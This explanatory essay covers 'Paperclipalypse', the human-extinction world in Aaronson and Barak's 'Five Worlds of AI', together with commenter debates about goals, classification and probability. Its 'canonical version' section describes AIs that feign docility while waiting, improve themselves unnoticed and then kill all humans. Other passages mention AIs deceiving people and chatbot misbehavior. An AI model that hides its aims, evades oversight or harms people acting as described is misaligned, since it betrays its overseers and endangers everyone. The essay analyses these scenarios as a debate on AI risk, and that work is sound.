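# Paperclipalypse: the human-extinction scenario in Aaronson and Barak's "Five Worlds of AI"

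## What the essay says

Paperclipalypse is a future in which superintelligent AI, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, drives humans to extinction. The AI may be hostile to people, or it may be indifferent to them and wipe them out as a side effect of something else.

In *Five Worlds of AI* (2023), the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak coined the name Paperclipalypse, along with names for four other futures: AI-Fizzle, Futurama, AI-Dystopia and Singularia. Their stated aim was to spell out the assumptions behind each future and what would follow from it, so that people arguing about the risks of AI could at least see where they disagreed. They declined to put probabilities on any of the five.

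Both authors are theorists. Aaronson holds a chair at the University of Texas at Austin and is known for his work in quantum computing, and Barak is a Harvard professor who works on cryptography and computational complexity. In *OpenAI!*, a blog post of June 2022, Aaronson announced a year's leave from Texas to work on the theory of AI safety at OpenAI, the company that built GPT-3, and admitted that he had kept the subject at a distance since about 2005. He stayed two years, according to *Scott Aaronson*, a biographical page from the World Science Festival. He was still at OpenAI when the essay came out, and AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want), had interviewed him about his work there two weeks before. By February 2024, within a year of the essay, Barak was also working on alignment at OpenAI.

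The essay appeared on April 27, 2023, on Aaronson's blog, Shtetl-Optimized. Three days later, Barak's blog, Windows on Theory, carried only a short notice, *5 worlds of AI* (2023), which sent readers to Aaronson's blog for the text and the discussion. Aaronson and Barak explain some of their points more clearly in their replies among the 147 comments there than in the post.

### The model: five worlds of complexity theory

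The essay opens with a joke. Aaronson and Barak write that AI has made incredible progress but still lags behind the theoretical computer science of the 1990s in one respect, because nobody has given whimsical names to five worlds it might lead to. The joke refers to Russell Impagliazzo, who did this for complexity theory.

Complexity theorists study how much work a computer must do to solve a problem. Their most famous open question is whether P equals NP, that is, whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Impagliazzo (1995), in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, pointed out that a bare yes or no would leave out much of what matters in practice. A code-maker needs problems that are hard in the typical case and not just in some rare one, and needs to know the answers to them. He therefore described five possible outcomes:

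- **Algorithmica**: P equals NP, or something close enough. Computers solve almost any optimization problem automatically, and they break any code just as easily.
- **Heuristica**: hard cases exist, but finding one is itself a hard problem, so the typical case is easy.
- **Pessiland**: hard cases are easy to produce, but nobody can produce one together with its answer. People get the difficulty and no cryptography in return. Impagliazzo thought this the worst of the five.
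- **Minicrypt**: one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. People can sign messages electronically, but two strangers cannot agree on a secret over an open line.
- **Cryptomania**: the two strangers can agree on a secret after all, and nearly every cryptographic task becomes possible.

Impagliazzo illustrated his worlds with an imagined Professor Grouse, the teacher who told the young Gauss to add up the numbers from 1 to 100 and now wants revenge. In Algorithmica, Grouse cannot stump Gauss. In Pessiland, he can pose a problem that Gauss cannot solve, but he cannot solve it either, which weakens his revenge. In Cryptomania, he can arrange for every pupil except Gauss to know the solution. Aaronson and Barak adopted Impagliazzo's method of fixing an assumption and then describing life under it.

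Barak had long been fond of Impagliazzo's five worlds. His comment on a complexity blog prompted a short summary there, *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds* (2004). In 2009 he helped organize a workshop on the five worlds, where Aaronson met his future wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz.

Aaronson and Barak point out where the analogy fails. Impagliazzo's worlds form a chain. If strangers can agree on secrets in public, one-way functions exist; if one-way functions exist, some problems are hard on average; and if some problems are hard on average, P does not equal NP. The only open question is where along the chain the conditions stop being true, which is why Impagliazzo could write, with some caveats, that his conditions "basically cover all eventualities". The answer is also already fixed. As Aaronson and Barak put it, the question for complexity theorists is "which world have we Platonically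 always lived in, without knowing it?"

AI's effects will depend on mathematics and computing power, but also on what people happen to discover and what laws they pass, so Aaronson and Barak present their five worlds as extreme cases. Humanity might end up in a mixture of them or in a world that none of them describes, or it might move from one to another over time. In the comments, Aaronson suggested that the worlds are points on a continuum, and that a sufficiently extreme AI-Dystopia would amount to Paperclipalypse.

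One reader, Daniel Paleka, thought the borrowed form was misleading for this reason. He wrote that the five examples are so far apart that the categories look well separated, even though two histories that differ in a single decision by one person could end in different categories. He concluded that the scheme sorts outcomes and gives nobody anything to act on. The claim that it gives nobody anything to act on seems too harsh, since Aaronson and Barak draw different lessons for regulation from different worlds. But he is right that the scheme sorts outcomes. A proof that one-way functions exist would rule out Algorithmica, Heuristica and Pessiland, while only events can rule out one of the AI worlds.

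### The decision tree and the other four worlds

A flowchart in the post sorts futures by three questions. The first is whether AI fizzles. If it does, the scenario is AI-Fizzle. If it does not, the second question is whether civilization will recognizably continue, and the third is whether the result is good. If civilization continues, a good result is Futurama and a bad one is AI-Dystopia. If it does not, a good result is Singularia and a bad one is Paperclipalypse.

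In **AI-Fizzle**, AI progress stalls fairly soon. AI still replaces some jobs and raises productivity, so it does better than cryptocurrency did, but it falls short of the expectations of 2023. Aaronson and Barak compare this to nuclear power, which thrilled people at first, but decades later most of its promise was unrealized. Many would blame politics for that more than engineering, and Aaronson and Barak wonder whether political decisions could make AI fizzle too. They also describe an economic route, in which the data and computation needed for each gain in performance and reliability grow so steeply that humans remain the cheaper and more dependable choice for most jobs.

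In **Futurama**, AI brings about a revolution on the scale of the scientific, industrial or information revolutions, but no larger. AI does much of the work of human experts at a small fraction of the cost, passes the Turing test and proves hard theorems, and people get used to it. They feel no more inferior to it than they do to a car that outruns them. AI stays a tool, and only a few fringe thinkers treat it as sentient. It reduces poverty and widens access to food, healthcare and education. When it does harm, the cause is nearly always human negligence or malice. Aaronson and Barak add that some systems may be so complex that the people who deploy them would do best to model them as possible adversaries and limit in advance the damage they could do. AI in this world may not always do what its owners wish, but its failures stay containable.

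**AI-Dystopia** has much the same technology as Futurama but far worse results. Governments and companies watch people much more extensively, many jobs disappear while a tiny elite grows rich, and existing inequalities and biases harden. Oppression also becomes easier because regimes no longer depend on people who can refuse orders or quietly subvert them. Aaronson and Barak concede that the line between this world and Futurama may depend partly on the observer. Some people look at present-day civilization and see billions lifted out of poverty, while others see a neoliberal dystopia.

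In **Singularia**, civilization does not continue in a recognizable form. AI becomes something like an alien civilization or a new species. The AIs act toward people "like benevolent gods", solve their material problems and give them unlimited abundance.

| World | Scale of change | AI as tool or agent | What happens to humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | Limited, comparable to nuclear power | Tool | Life goes on, with some jobs gone and productivity somewhat higher |
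| Futurama | Comparable to the industrial revolution | Tool | Most people are better off |
| AI-Dystopia | Comparable to the industrial revolution | Tool, largely in the hands of governments, companies and a small elite | Most people lose work, privacy and power |
| Singularia | Civilization as we know it ends | Agent | People live in abundance under AI's care |
| Paperclipalypse | Civilization as we know it ends | Agent | Humans die out |

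The distinction between AI as a tool and AI as an agent appears in the essay's prose but not in its flowchart. It coincides with the flowchart's split over whether civilization continues, and also with a divide between two groups of people. A commenter who signed as matt observed that one camp in the AI debate worries about Futurama versus AI-Dystopia and the other about Singularia versus Paperclipalypse, so it is no wonder that they agree on nothing. Aaronson had described the same divide a year earlier, between people who worry about biased algorithms and people who worry about superhuman AI destroying the planet, and had called the two concerns extremes of a single continuum.

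### Paperclipalypse: the core

Singularia and Paperclipalypse share the same technical assumptions, which Aaronson and Barak set out in their description of Singularia. Up to now, more capable AI has required ever more data and computing power, and people have supplied both. In these two worlds, AI gets stronger at an increasing pace without data, hardware or energy from humans. It improves its own intellectual abilities, partly by doing new science, and it acts in the physical world as an agent with goals, whether by design or by accident.

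Singularia and Paperclipalypse differ in how the AIs then treat people. Aaronson and Barak do not say what would determine this. In Singularia the AIs are benevolent "whether by careful design or just as a byproduct of their human origins", which could mean either successful safety research or luck.

Paperclipalypse adds only a little to the shared assumptions. The AIs either actively oppose human existence or are indifferent to it in a way that causes extinction as a byproduct. They develop no morality comparable to human morality. They also do not think that a diversity of species could be useful to them in the long run, a belief that might lead even AIs without any morality to keep humans around. Barak personally doubts this last condition. He argued in the comments that the future is uncertain even for a very intelligent being, so such a being would have reason to conserve other species,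 much as a university that means to last for centuries has to be careful with its endowment.

"Five Worlds of AI" likens the outcome to what happened between *Homo sapiens* and the Neanderthals, with AI in the place of *Homo sapiens*, and doesn't elaborate. The example shows how little the scenario's core requires, since the Neanderthals disappeared over thousands of years and nobody had to plan it. A slow displacement, in which AIs take over more and more of what people need to live, would fit the core as well as a sudden massacre would.

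### Paperclipalypse: the canonical version

Most people picture a sudden massacre, which Aaronson and Barak describe separately as the "canonical" depiction. The paperclips come from this version. The philosopher Nick Bostrom put forward the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, some twenty years before the essay. A line of Bostrom's in Faculty's *Marc Warner discusses the potential of narrow AI*, an AI company's repost of a newspaper article, gives the outcome as "a lot of paperclips but no humans". In The Week's *AI*, a magazine explainer, the AI takes over nearly all human resources for its task, people try to stop it, and it removes them as an obstacle. The magazine also gives a version with a worthier goal, in which an AI ordered to solve climate change finds that the fastest way to end carbon emissions is to end humanity.

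In The Week's telling, somebody gives the AI an order and the AI takes it too literally. Aaronson and Barak have a different origin in mind. Their AIs come out of some optimization procedure, as machine-learning systems do, and perhaps for that reason end up with a goal that is "strong but weirdly-specific" and that nobody need have asked for. The continued existence of humans is at best a hindrance to it. From there the canonical story runs as follows:

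1. The AIs play out the possible scenarios and conclude, within milliseconds, that the best solution is to kill all humans. A plan takes them a few milliseconds more.
2. If conditions are not yet ripe, they wait, and in the meantime they pretend to be docile tools.
3. They improve themselves so quickly that people might not even notice.
4. They strike without any smaller disaster beforehand. No AI "merely" kills a few thousand people first and raises the kind of alarm that followed September 11.

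While the AIs wait, pretending to be docile, the world looks like Futurama, as Aaronson and Barak acknowledge. Someone living through those years could therefore answer every question in the flowchart from the available evidence and still arrive at the wrong world.

None of these details is part of the core scenario, but readers have often confused the two. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, objected in a comment on the post that the scenario doesn't require a single peculiar goal. Barak replied that he and Aaronson had been careful to present such a goal as the canonical depiction of Paperclipalypse and "not the only way it can arise". The text supports him, though the name associates every version with paperclips.

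### Later use

Aaronson returned to the scheme in a talk at MindFest, a conference in Florida, and posted a written version on his blog on February 12, 2024. He also gave a shorter version at TEDxPaloAlto. *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI* is mostly about what people would still be for if AI went well, and Aaronson says near the start that he will not directly address how to keep AIs from killing everyone. But he first runs through the possible futures, then shows the decision tree for anyone who has "lost track".

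Aaronson's spoken summary does not quite match the tree. In 2023, "Five Worlds of AI" compared an AI that fizzled to nuclear power and used the information revolution as a benchmark for Futurama. Ten months later, he said that even if progress fizzled, language models might prove as transformative as the internet. He also described a future in which AI is to humans as humans are to chimpanzees, but never treats humans as they have treated chimpanzees. Human life would then change "merely" as much as it had over the previous 20,000 years, for good or ill or both. That is too large a change for Futurama, where AI is a tool with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution, but Aaronson does not present it as the end of civilization. The futures described under the same names had shifted, as one would expect of extreme cases without fixed borders.

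The public forecasting site Metaculus turned the five worlds into a question, *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?*, which opened on January 22, 2024, and is due to resolve on January 1, 2050. The title leaves out Barak's name. The question also drops the essay's caveat that the worlds could mix or follow one another, because it allows only one answer.

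## Deciding whether a future counts as Paperclipalypse

Aaronson and Barak give two slightly different rules for recognizing Paperclipalypse. Under the flowchart, a future counts if civilization as we know it ends and the result is bad, but the prose also requires that hostile or indifferent AIs cause human extinction. Most of the cases people have argued about meet the first rule but not the second.

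### Did AI stall?

A stall means that AI falls short of 2023 expectations, so whether a future counts as one depends partly on whose expectations are used. A commenter named Sam asked Aaronson how he would classify the present, when software could pass a physics course but robots could not pick strawberries. Aaronson found this hard to answer because the categories describe the difference between today's world and a future one. He wrote that the present was by definition closest to AI-Fizzle, but that anyone more struck by the speed of progress might place it nearer to Futurama or AI-Dystopia, "depending on your politics".

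Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, defined a fizzle more broadly. He guessed that even if models never got much better than GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, what people built with them would amount to another industrial revolution. He therefore counted Futurama as a fizzle, along with any other outcome in which AI leaves civilization recognizable indefinitely.

A stall might also be temporary. A reader named jonathan preferred to think of low, medium and high capability as phases that humanity will pass through unless it decides to stop. A trader in the Manifold prediction market *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?* wondered whether AI-Fizzle would include a world war that ended AI research. It probably would, since Aaronson and Barak raise the possibility of a fizzle "by political fiat".

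### Does civilization recognizably continue?

In a comment under the post, Barak suggested that changes in GDP might distinguish AI-Fizzle from Futurama and AI-Dystopia, and those two from Singularia and Paperclipalypse. He linked to a plot of world GDP's growth rate but set no thresholds.

Barak returned to the subject in *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025). US GDP per person has grown by roughly 2% a year for 150 years, doubling every 35 years, and neither electrification nor the Internet changed that. If AI made GDP double every decade, as it did in Japan after the Second World War, growth would be about 7% a year. Barak believes that a change as large as the industrial revolution would show up in GDP. But Futurama may be smaller than that, because "Five Worlds of AI" also likens it to the information revolution, and Barak says computers did not change the 2% trend.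 Growth rates alone would not distinguish a Futurama of that size from AI-Fizzle.

The upper boundary is also unclear. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), in a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, modeled three paths for the US economy. With modest change, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. With extreme change, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then and GDP grows by 15% a year. No country has sustained growth like that, but people in the model still lose jobs and look for new ones, so civilization seems to continue recognizably. According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Anthropic's economists think it could become clear in the next year or two which path the economy is on, though other shocks may hide the early signs.

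Real GDP growth can also stay low while production explodes, because it is an average of growth across goods, weighted by what people spend on each. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on GDP growth* (trammell, 2025) describes an economy with a single good, whose output grows by 2% a year. Full automation then makes a second good possible. People already have enough of the old good, so they spend all their extra income on the new one, and after 14 years the old good accounts for only 1/67 of spending. If output of the old good now doubles every year while output of the new one stays the same, GDP grows by 100%/67, or 1.5% a year, which is slower than before automation. trammell does not consider this a strong reason to expect slow growth, but it does show that slow growth would not prove that little had changed.

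For Paperclipalypse in particular, timing is the bigger problem. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that people could lose most of their ability to prevent a disaster years before economic growth picks up. An AI that cost a million dollars a day to run could direct a political faction, but transforming the whole economy takes AI that is cheaper than workers, plus years of building factories. He also pointed out that European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, while world growth did not really take off until about 1850. Kokotajlo calls his arguments inconclusive, but if he is right, an economist watching the growth rate could conclude that AI had fizzled during the years when humanity lost control.

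Barak's measure was never meant to separate Singularia from Paperclipalypse. Wynne and Derr, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, do separate them in *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*. Their chart of GDP per person, which runs to 2050, has one line for an AI that ends scarcity and another for human extinction. In the canonical version of Paperclipalypse, the AIs strike without warning, so nobody would know which line the world was on until it was too late.

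### Are humans extinct, and is AI the cause?

Aaronson blurred the extinction test by remarking that a sufficiently extreme AI-Dystopia amounts to Paperclipalypse. Bystander, the commenter he was answering, agreed only from the point of view of people without power. The two may feel alike to them, but bystander argued that they would have to do completely different things to prevent an AI-Dystopia, because there other people give the orders. Bystander is right to keep the cases separate, because a dystopia that leaves its rulers alive is not an extinction, however bad it is for everybody else.

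The cause of extinction can also make a case hard to classify. Suppose a few people use AI as a tool to design a virus that kills everyone. Civilization ends and the result is bad, so the flowchart leads to Paperclipalypse. But the AI was not pursuing any goal of its own, and the technology could be the same as in Futurama. The prose definition excludes this case, and following it seems wise because the danger comes from the people using the AI. Manifold's market uses the looser terms "extinction or similar" and has moderators decide in 2150, so its forecasts cover a slightly different question.

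### Does the AI need one strange goal?

Yudkowsky's comment under the post is the clearest argument that a future can count as Paperclipalypse even if the AI's goal is neither simple nor strange. Suppose, he wrote, that machine learning produces a mind that reflects on itself and settles into thousands of small desires. Nine-tenths of them are easy to satisfy, but satisfying the rest could use up all the nearby galaxies. The best way to satisfy the whole collection includes neither happy humans nor any other interesting civilization. For humans, the outcome is the same as if the AI had wanted only paperclips. Yudkowsky had meant paperclips to stand for any end result without value, not for a simple goal. He compared the emphasis on a strange goal to the reasoning of a dog in a burning house who thinks the fire is unlikely to approach from exactly 12.7 degrees north.

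This shows that the goal needn't be simple, but the argument still requires that some of the desires be insatiable and that none of them depend on humans flourishing. Yudkowsky argued that very few of the goals that accidents of training could produce have happy humans as their best outcome. He gave no reason to expect insatiable desires, and a commenter named Shion Arita challenged him on this. Arita argued that humans may want to fill galaxies because natural selection shaped them as self-replicators, and that there is no evidence that AI training pushes in the same direction.

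Barak replied that a thousand strong goals are basically the same thing as one. By "strong" he meant a goal that implies using up all the nearby galaxies, and he thought that humanity has no such goal. Most people would recoil from any aim, however noble, that took even all the resources of the Earth, and they have become more careful about other species over time. Why would AIs be different? Barak could think of two reasons that Yudkowsky might have, and rejected both:

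- **AIs come out of an optimization procedure.** Barak answered that deep learning works so well because a system trained on one narrow objective, such as predicting the next word, develops many other abilities along the way. That is true of abilities, but it doesn't show that the system's desires will be moderate.
- **AIs might predict the future so well that they would know humans will never be useful.** Barak thinks the future too uncertain for that, whatever the intelligence. An AI that could see centuries ahead would presumably also want to survive beyond them.

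A commenter named Jisk objected that Barak had misread Yudkowsky, who expected most of the AI's desires to be weak and a few to be strong by chance. Jisk thought that a few strong goals were virtually guaranteed among so many, because human psychology shows that strong goals are possible. Barak couldn't see why it mattered whether all of the thousand goals were strong or only ten. He was right, since either way the AI wants something it can never have enough of. Jisk also called paperclip maximizing an "absolute inevitability" wherever chance sets the goals, but this claim is much weaker than it sounds, because nobody in the thread had said how training picks goals at random. Another commenter, Ilio, brought up Bertrand's paradox, in which the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle can be a third, a half or a quarter, depending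 on what "random" means.

That left Barak's claim that a prudent AI would conserve humans, for which he gave two more arguments in later comments. First, an AI whose goals might change cannot know what it will need, so it shouldn't burn all the fossil fuel or kill all the people. Second, an AI with whole galaxies at its disposal would have little reason to wipe out the population of one planet. He asked whether people would destroy a small island if they discovered that *Homo erectus* still lived there.

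A commenter named Paul had already suggested to Barak that a prudent AI could use fewer resources by keeping a few humans in small zoos, or by storing DNA and printing flesh from it when needed, much as people are learning to make synthetic meat. Either would preserve the option of having humans around, while free humans might build a rival AI. This seems a strong reply, because uncertainty about the future is a reason to keep something in whatever form is safest and uses the fewest resources, and that need not be a free civilization. Barak's argument could still rule out Paperclipalypse in the strict sense if the AI kept humans in a zoo, but not if it kept only their DNA, since humans would then be extinct.

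Another weakness of the island comparison is that it only gives a reason to doubt that an AI would go out of its way to kill people, and people have wiped out many species without deciding to. Tyson, another commenter, added that an AI that cared about the diversity of life might hold these extinctions against humans and prefer whales, gorillas or elephants.

### Hard cases

Readers of the essay proposed futures that fit none of its five worlds well. Other futures come from *Life 3.0*, a book by the physicist Max Tegmark. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarizes the book's 12 scenarios. Tegmark's "Conquerors", in which AI decides that humans are a threat or a waste of resources and gets rid of them, is clearly Paperclipalypse. The table shows how some harder cases are classified under each rule.

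| Future | Paperclipalypse by the prose? | Paperclipalypse by the flowchart? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI's blunder kills everyone | Yes, unless the AI meant well | Yes |
| AI keeps humans alive in misery | No | Yes |
| "Zookeeper": AI keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals | No | Yes |
| AI-run corporations exhaust the planet's resources | Only if everyone dies | Only once civilization ends |
| AIs wipe out humans and go on to lead worthwhile lives | Yes | Depends on whether their lives make the result good |
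| "Descendants": AIs replace humans, who accept them as heirs | Doubtful | Probably not |

Ilya Zakharevich commented under the post that a superintelligence might be street-smart without being wise. It might plan too short a time ahead, or ignore Knightian uncertainty, where no well-founded probability can be assigned. Or it might bet three times the share of its wealth that would be best for long-run growth, which leads to ruin. In this scenario, humanity and the AI both disappear. This is also an answer to Barak's conservation argument, which depends on the AI being prudent.

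Aaronson called the blunder a variant of Paperclipalypse. He wrote that telling the two apart would require asking whether the AI would "regret" having destroyed the world, which might have no well-defined answer. Zakharevich replied that controlling an AI would be a very different task if the danger came from its nearsightedness rather than its goals. Both seem right, because Aaronson was classifying outcomes and Zakharevich was thinking about prevention. Aaronson soon took up the idea in another post, imagining an AI that destroys the world "by mistake" while trying to save it. Such an AI is neither hostile nor indifferent, so it falls outside the prose definition, even though humans would still go extinct.

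**Misery.** A commenter named Christopher proposed "Suffocalypse", in which researchers get an AI to care about keeping humans alive but switch it on before it shares the rest of their values. It might keep people drugged in tiny cages, or make them box in a ring forever. Futures with suffering on a vast scale are called s-risks. Counting them as Paperclipalypse would hide Suffocalypse's distinctive cause, safety work that half succeeds. Tegmark's "Zookeeper" is a similar but milder scenario, and roughly what Paul thought a prudent AI would choose.

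**AI-run corporations.** A reader signing as MyName proposed "Autocapitalism", in which AI agents found and run companies that pursue income more efficiently and ruthlessly than today's companies do. They use up resources, as in Paperclipalypse, and divide society, as in AI-Dystopia, and there is nobody to send to jail. The case is hard to classify because Aaronson and Barak treat AI as a tool in AI-Dystopia, whereas these companies have no human in charge. AI-Dystopia is still the closer fit as long as people live in a recognizable society. If the companies eventually left people nothing to live on, the future would become a slow Paperclipalypse, even though no AI had set out to kill anyone.

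**Worthwhile successors.** Isaac Grosof, an early commenter, felt no special attachment to the human species. Grosof defined Singularia as any future in which some kind of being leads an interesting and joyful life, and Paperclipalypse as one in which no being ever does again. Mowshowitz treated human survival as a separate question and divided the futures in which humans go extinct into two kinds. In "The Void", whatever the AIs make of the universe has no more value than paperclips. In "Codeville", the AIs are doing something that people might plausibly value.

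Mowshowitz understands the economist Robin Hanson to be saying that Codevilles are the good futures actually available, and that a humanity stuck on one planet would be little better than The Void. Mowshowitz rejects this view and does not accept replacing humans with whatever programs are best at turning computing power into more computing power, even if everyone now alive kept their property and died of old age. He allows that some Codevilles might be good enough, but he doesn't expect the likely ones to be.

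The essay *varieties of doom* supposes that successors with a humanlike temperament, who learned from human culture, would realize 70% of the value that humans could have realized by settling the universe. Its author then prefers a 10% chance that such successors kill everyone to a 15% chance of a nuclear war that kills 95% of people and permanently ends industrial civilization. The figures are assumed, but they show how much the value of a future without humans depends on the kind of successor, which the word "extinction" doesn't specify.

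In Tegmark's "Descendants", the AIs give humanity "a graceful exit", and people regard them much as parents regard a child who has outdone them. Humans die out because AIs replace them, but the AIs are not indifferent and the people approve. Neither the comparison with the Neanderthals nor the word "doom" fits well here. It seems best to call all of these futures extinctions and to keep Paperclipalypse for those where the AIs were hostile or indifferent.

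### Radical change with mixed results

Malcolm S, another commenter, thought that Aaronson and Barak had left out an entire kind of future, in which civilization changes dramatically and people disagree about whether the change is good. He had in mind something like Hanson's *The Age of Em*, a book about an economy of uploaded minds. Aaronson answered that the essay covers this, since it concedes that some people might see Futurama where others see AI-Dystopia. But those are worlds of moderate change, Malcolm S replied, and he placed the five worlds on a grid. The first number is the amount of change, from 0 to 2, and the second is how good the change is, from −2 to +2:

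- AI-Fizzle: (0, 0)
- Futurama: (1, +1)
- AI-Dystopia: (1, −1)
- Singularia: (2, +2)
- Paperclipalypse: (2, −2)

There is nothing at (2, 0), which Malcolm S believed Hanson considers far more likely than either extreme.

Mowshowitz would put no futures at that point. He argued that once AIs are powerful enough, they decide how to arrange all the matter within reach, and that most arrangements either don't include humans or make it impossible for them to survive. He thinks futures in which AIs keep people as pets or preserve the Earth as a museum come mostly from storytellers' need for a way that things might kind of be fine. His argument assumes that the AIs act more or less as one and that nothing restrains them. Another commenter, Sid, imagined a long conflict without a winner, in which millions of AI agents, none of them very powerful alone, compete with humans for resources and prove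 hard to shut down. A Manifold trader asked what would happen if there were several gods, "some benevolent and some less so". "Five Worlds of AI" has no category for either future, though neither is obviously less plausible than a single decision by all AIs to kill everyone.

Daniel Paleka's complaint about nearly identical histories applies especially to Singularia and Paperclipalypse, since two worlds could have the same machines and laws and differ only in some detail of how one AI was trained. Aaronson and Barak did not answer him. A definition can reasonably put such similar worlds in different categories, just as a tiny difference can separate a near miss from a collision. But this means that a world's close resemblance to Singularia is little evidence that it is far from Paperclipalypse.

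Paleka also had a smaller complaint, that the essay describes more variety among the good outcomes than among the bad ones. He thought the history of technology suggests the reverse, and cited the Anna Karenina principle, which comes from Tolstoy's line that happy families are all alike while each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. Nearly all of the hard cases are new ways for things to go wrong, which supports his view.

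## Putting a probability on it

"Five Worlds of AI" gives no probability for Paperclipalypse or any of the other worlds. But Aaronson and Barak wrote that the practical effect of regulating AI depends largely on which worlds people consider most likely, so a reader who wants to act on the essay has to find probabilities elsewhere.

A commenter named lewikee worried that people without background knowledge who see five possibilities and no probabilities often just assume 20% each. That figure depends on how the paper happens to divide up the possibilities. A reader who knew no more about AI but gave even odds at each of the flowchart's three questions would put AI-Fizzle at 50% and each of the other four worlds at 12.5%.

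### Why Aaronson and Barak gave no numbers

lewikee thought that one comparison, at least, was uncontroversial. Without a lot of alignment work, the futures in which AI ends civilization as we know it would nearly all be Paperclipalypse and hardly ever Singularia. The reason was much the same as Yudkowsky's, that few of the values a runaway AI might end up with would suit humans.

Aaronson answered that this is uncontroversial only for people who share Yudkowsky's assumptions and see a superintelligence as a more or less random draw from all possible superintelligences that aren't too complex. He compared this to complexity theory, where random objects can be a poor guide to the ones people care about. A Boolean function takes a string of zeros and ones and returns yes or no. For long strings, computing almost every such function takes an astronomically large circuit, but comparing two numbers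 takes only a small one. If the AIs that people build, and the later AIs that develop out of them, are equally unlike random draws, then we learn nothing useful from counting possible minds, and Aaronson is left simply not knowing, or with Knightian uncertainty.

lewikee replied that the argument had been about AIs that people are likely to build, and not about random ones. Whatever rules people give an AI will have flaws, and an AI that can improve itself may decide that other rules are better. Natural selection shaped humans to survive and reproduce, and they ended up enjoying music, which would have been hard to predict. lewikee compared building such an AI to pointing a car west, tying the steering wheel in place, putting a brick on the accelerator and expecting the car to go perfectly west.

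Aaronson objected that a car doesn't know it is about to hit a tree, whereas an AI would start out with all of humanity's intellectual output. In his experience with language models, many aspects of alignment got easier as the models became more intelligent, because people could tell a model how to behave and it understood. A commenter named Nick doubted this, citing Sydney, the undesired persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot had taken on. Aaronson then qualified his claim, saying that alignment gets easier insofar as an AI better understands what people want, but harder insofar as its failures can do more damage.

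The car comparison has much the same weakness as the random draw. It relies on west being only one of many directions, and it assumes that a drifting AI could go in any of them. But Aaronson's reply doesn't settle the question either, since an AI could understand exactly what people want and not care. The exchange gives reasons to think that either outcome is possible, but no way to calculate how likely each one is.

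Aaronson said that he kept switching between the optimistic view and Yudkowsky's, as people do with the drawing that can be a duck or a rabbit. He felt he could contribute mainly by undermining other people's confidence, whatever they were confident about. Barak didn't understand how lewikee could be so confident in guessing what self-improving superintelligent AIs would do. He wrote that people can make up stories in which AIs kill everyone and stories in which they don't, but "there is really no space of probabilities here". His point seems to be that nobody can list the possible outcomes for superintelligent AIs and say how much weight each deserves, as one can with dice.

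Someone who refuses to put a probability on Paperclipalypse may end up planning as if the probability were zero. Aaronson made the same kind of mistake about when superhuman AI would arrive. In a 2009 podcast with Yudkowsky, he said that it might plausibly take thousands of years, and he thought of this as radical uncertainty. In *On being wrong about AI*, a December 2023 post, he admitted that he had placed the burden of proof only on people who predicted dramatic change. He concluded that nobody should use radical ignorance as an excuse to assume, in practice, that everything will stay basically the same.

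Daniel Reeves, another commenter on the essay, was just as suspicious of confidence, but he did give a number. Every branch of the flowchart seemed hugely uncertain to him, so he found it hard to put the probability of Paperclipalypse much below 5% or 10%, and he thought even 1% would be terrifying. He didn't show a calculation, but a simple one could produce a similar figure. Someone who gives each of the flowchart's three steps toward Paperclipalypse a 37% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, gets 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37, or about 5%. To get down to 1%, they would have to lower all three chances to about 22%, or be very confident that one of the steps won't happen.

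This is a good argument against anyone who claims to be unsure about every step yet dismisses the outcome. It is weaker against someone with a specific reason to rule out one step, such as a reason to think AI will remain a tool. The 37% is also no better founded than the 5% calculated from it.

### Aaronson's 2%

Aaronson once gave a probability of his own, after some readers misunderstood a different number. He had written that he might have a "Faust parameter" of up to 0.02, meaning the largest risk of existential catastrophe he would accept if the reward were answers to the deepest questions people have asked. Some people took this for his estimate of the risk from AI, and Mowshowitz asked him why it was so low. But someone who would accept a 2% risk might believe that the actual risk is 0.1%, or 50%.

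Aaronson answered Mowshowitz in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, published in March 2023, the month before "Five Worlds of AI". He gave a probability of around 2% that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction. He thought it about as likely, or maybe more likely, that the race would play a central role in saving humanity, and he favored going ahead with AI research "with extreme caution". The estimate is easy to confuse with the Faust parameter because they happen to be the same number.

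Aaronson's 2% estimate covers only an existential catastrophe in which AI is the central cause. He put the chance of one from any cause in the coming century much higher, because of nuclear war, runaway climate change and the collapse of ecosystems. He expected AI to be involved in any such catastrophe, because it would be involved in everything people do, and he imagined the survivors still arguing about how much of a role it had played.

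By December 2023, Aaronson was describing the 2% more narrowly, as his probability for the classic scenario that resembles the paperclip maximizer. The figure he gave in March could have included extinction by a virus that people designed with AI, which the later one excludes. Neither is quite the probability of Paperclipalypse, which also includes slow displacement by indifferent AIs.

Aaronson gave a low figure partly because he doubted the orthogonality thesis, the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. He agreed that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips. But in the doomers' account, this AI would master human moral philosophy in order to deceive people and never use it to question its own goal. Aaronson thought this possible but far from automatic, since education has improved people's goals as well as their abilities, as with the abolition of slavery.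 He also cited the Second World War, which he thought the more moral side won partly because it attracted the smarter and more thoughtful people.

A commenter who signed as AG answered that German universities had been among the best in the world, arguably right up to the Nazi takeover. Another problem is that all this evidence comes from humans. People share a great deal before anyone educates them, including some capacity for sympathy, and learning may improve their goals only because it builds on what they already share. Aaronson's doubts are a reason to be less certain of doom than Yudkowsky is, but they don't support the specific figure of 2%.

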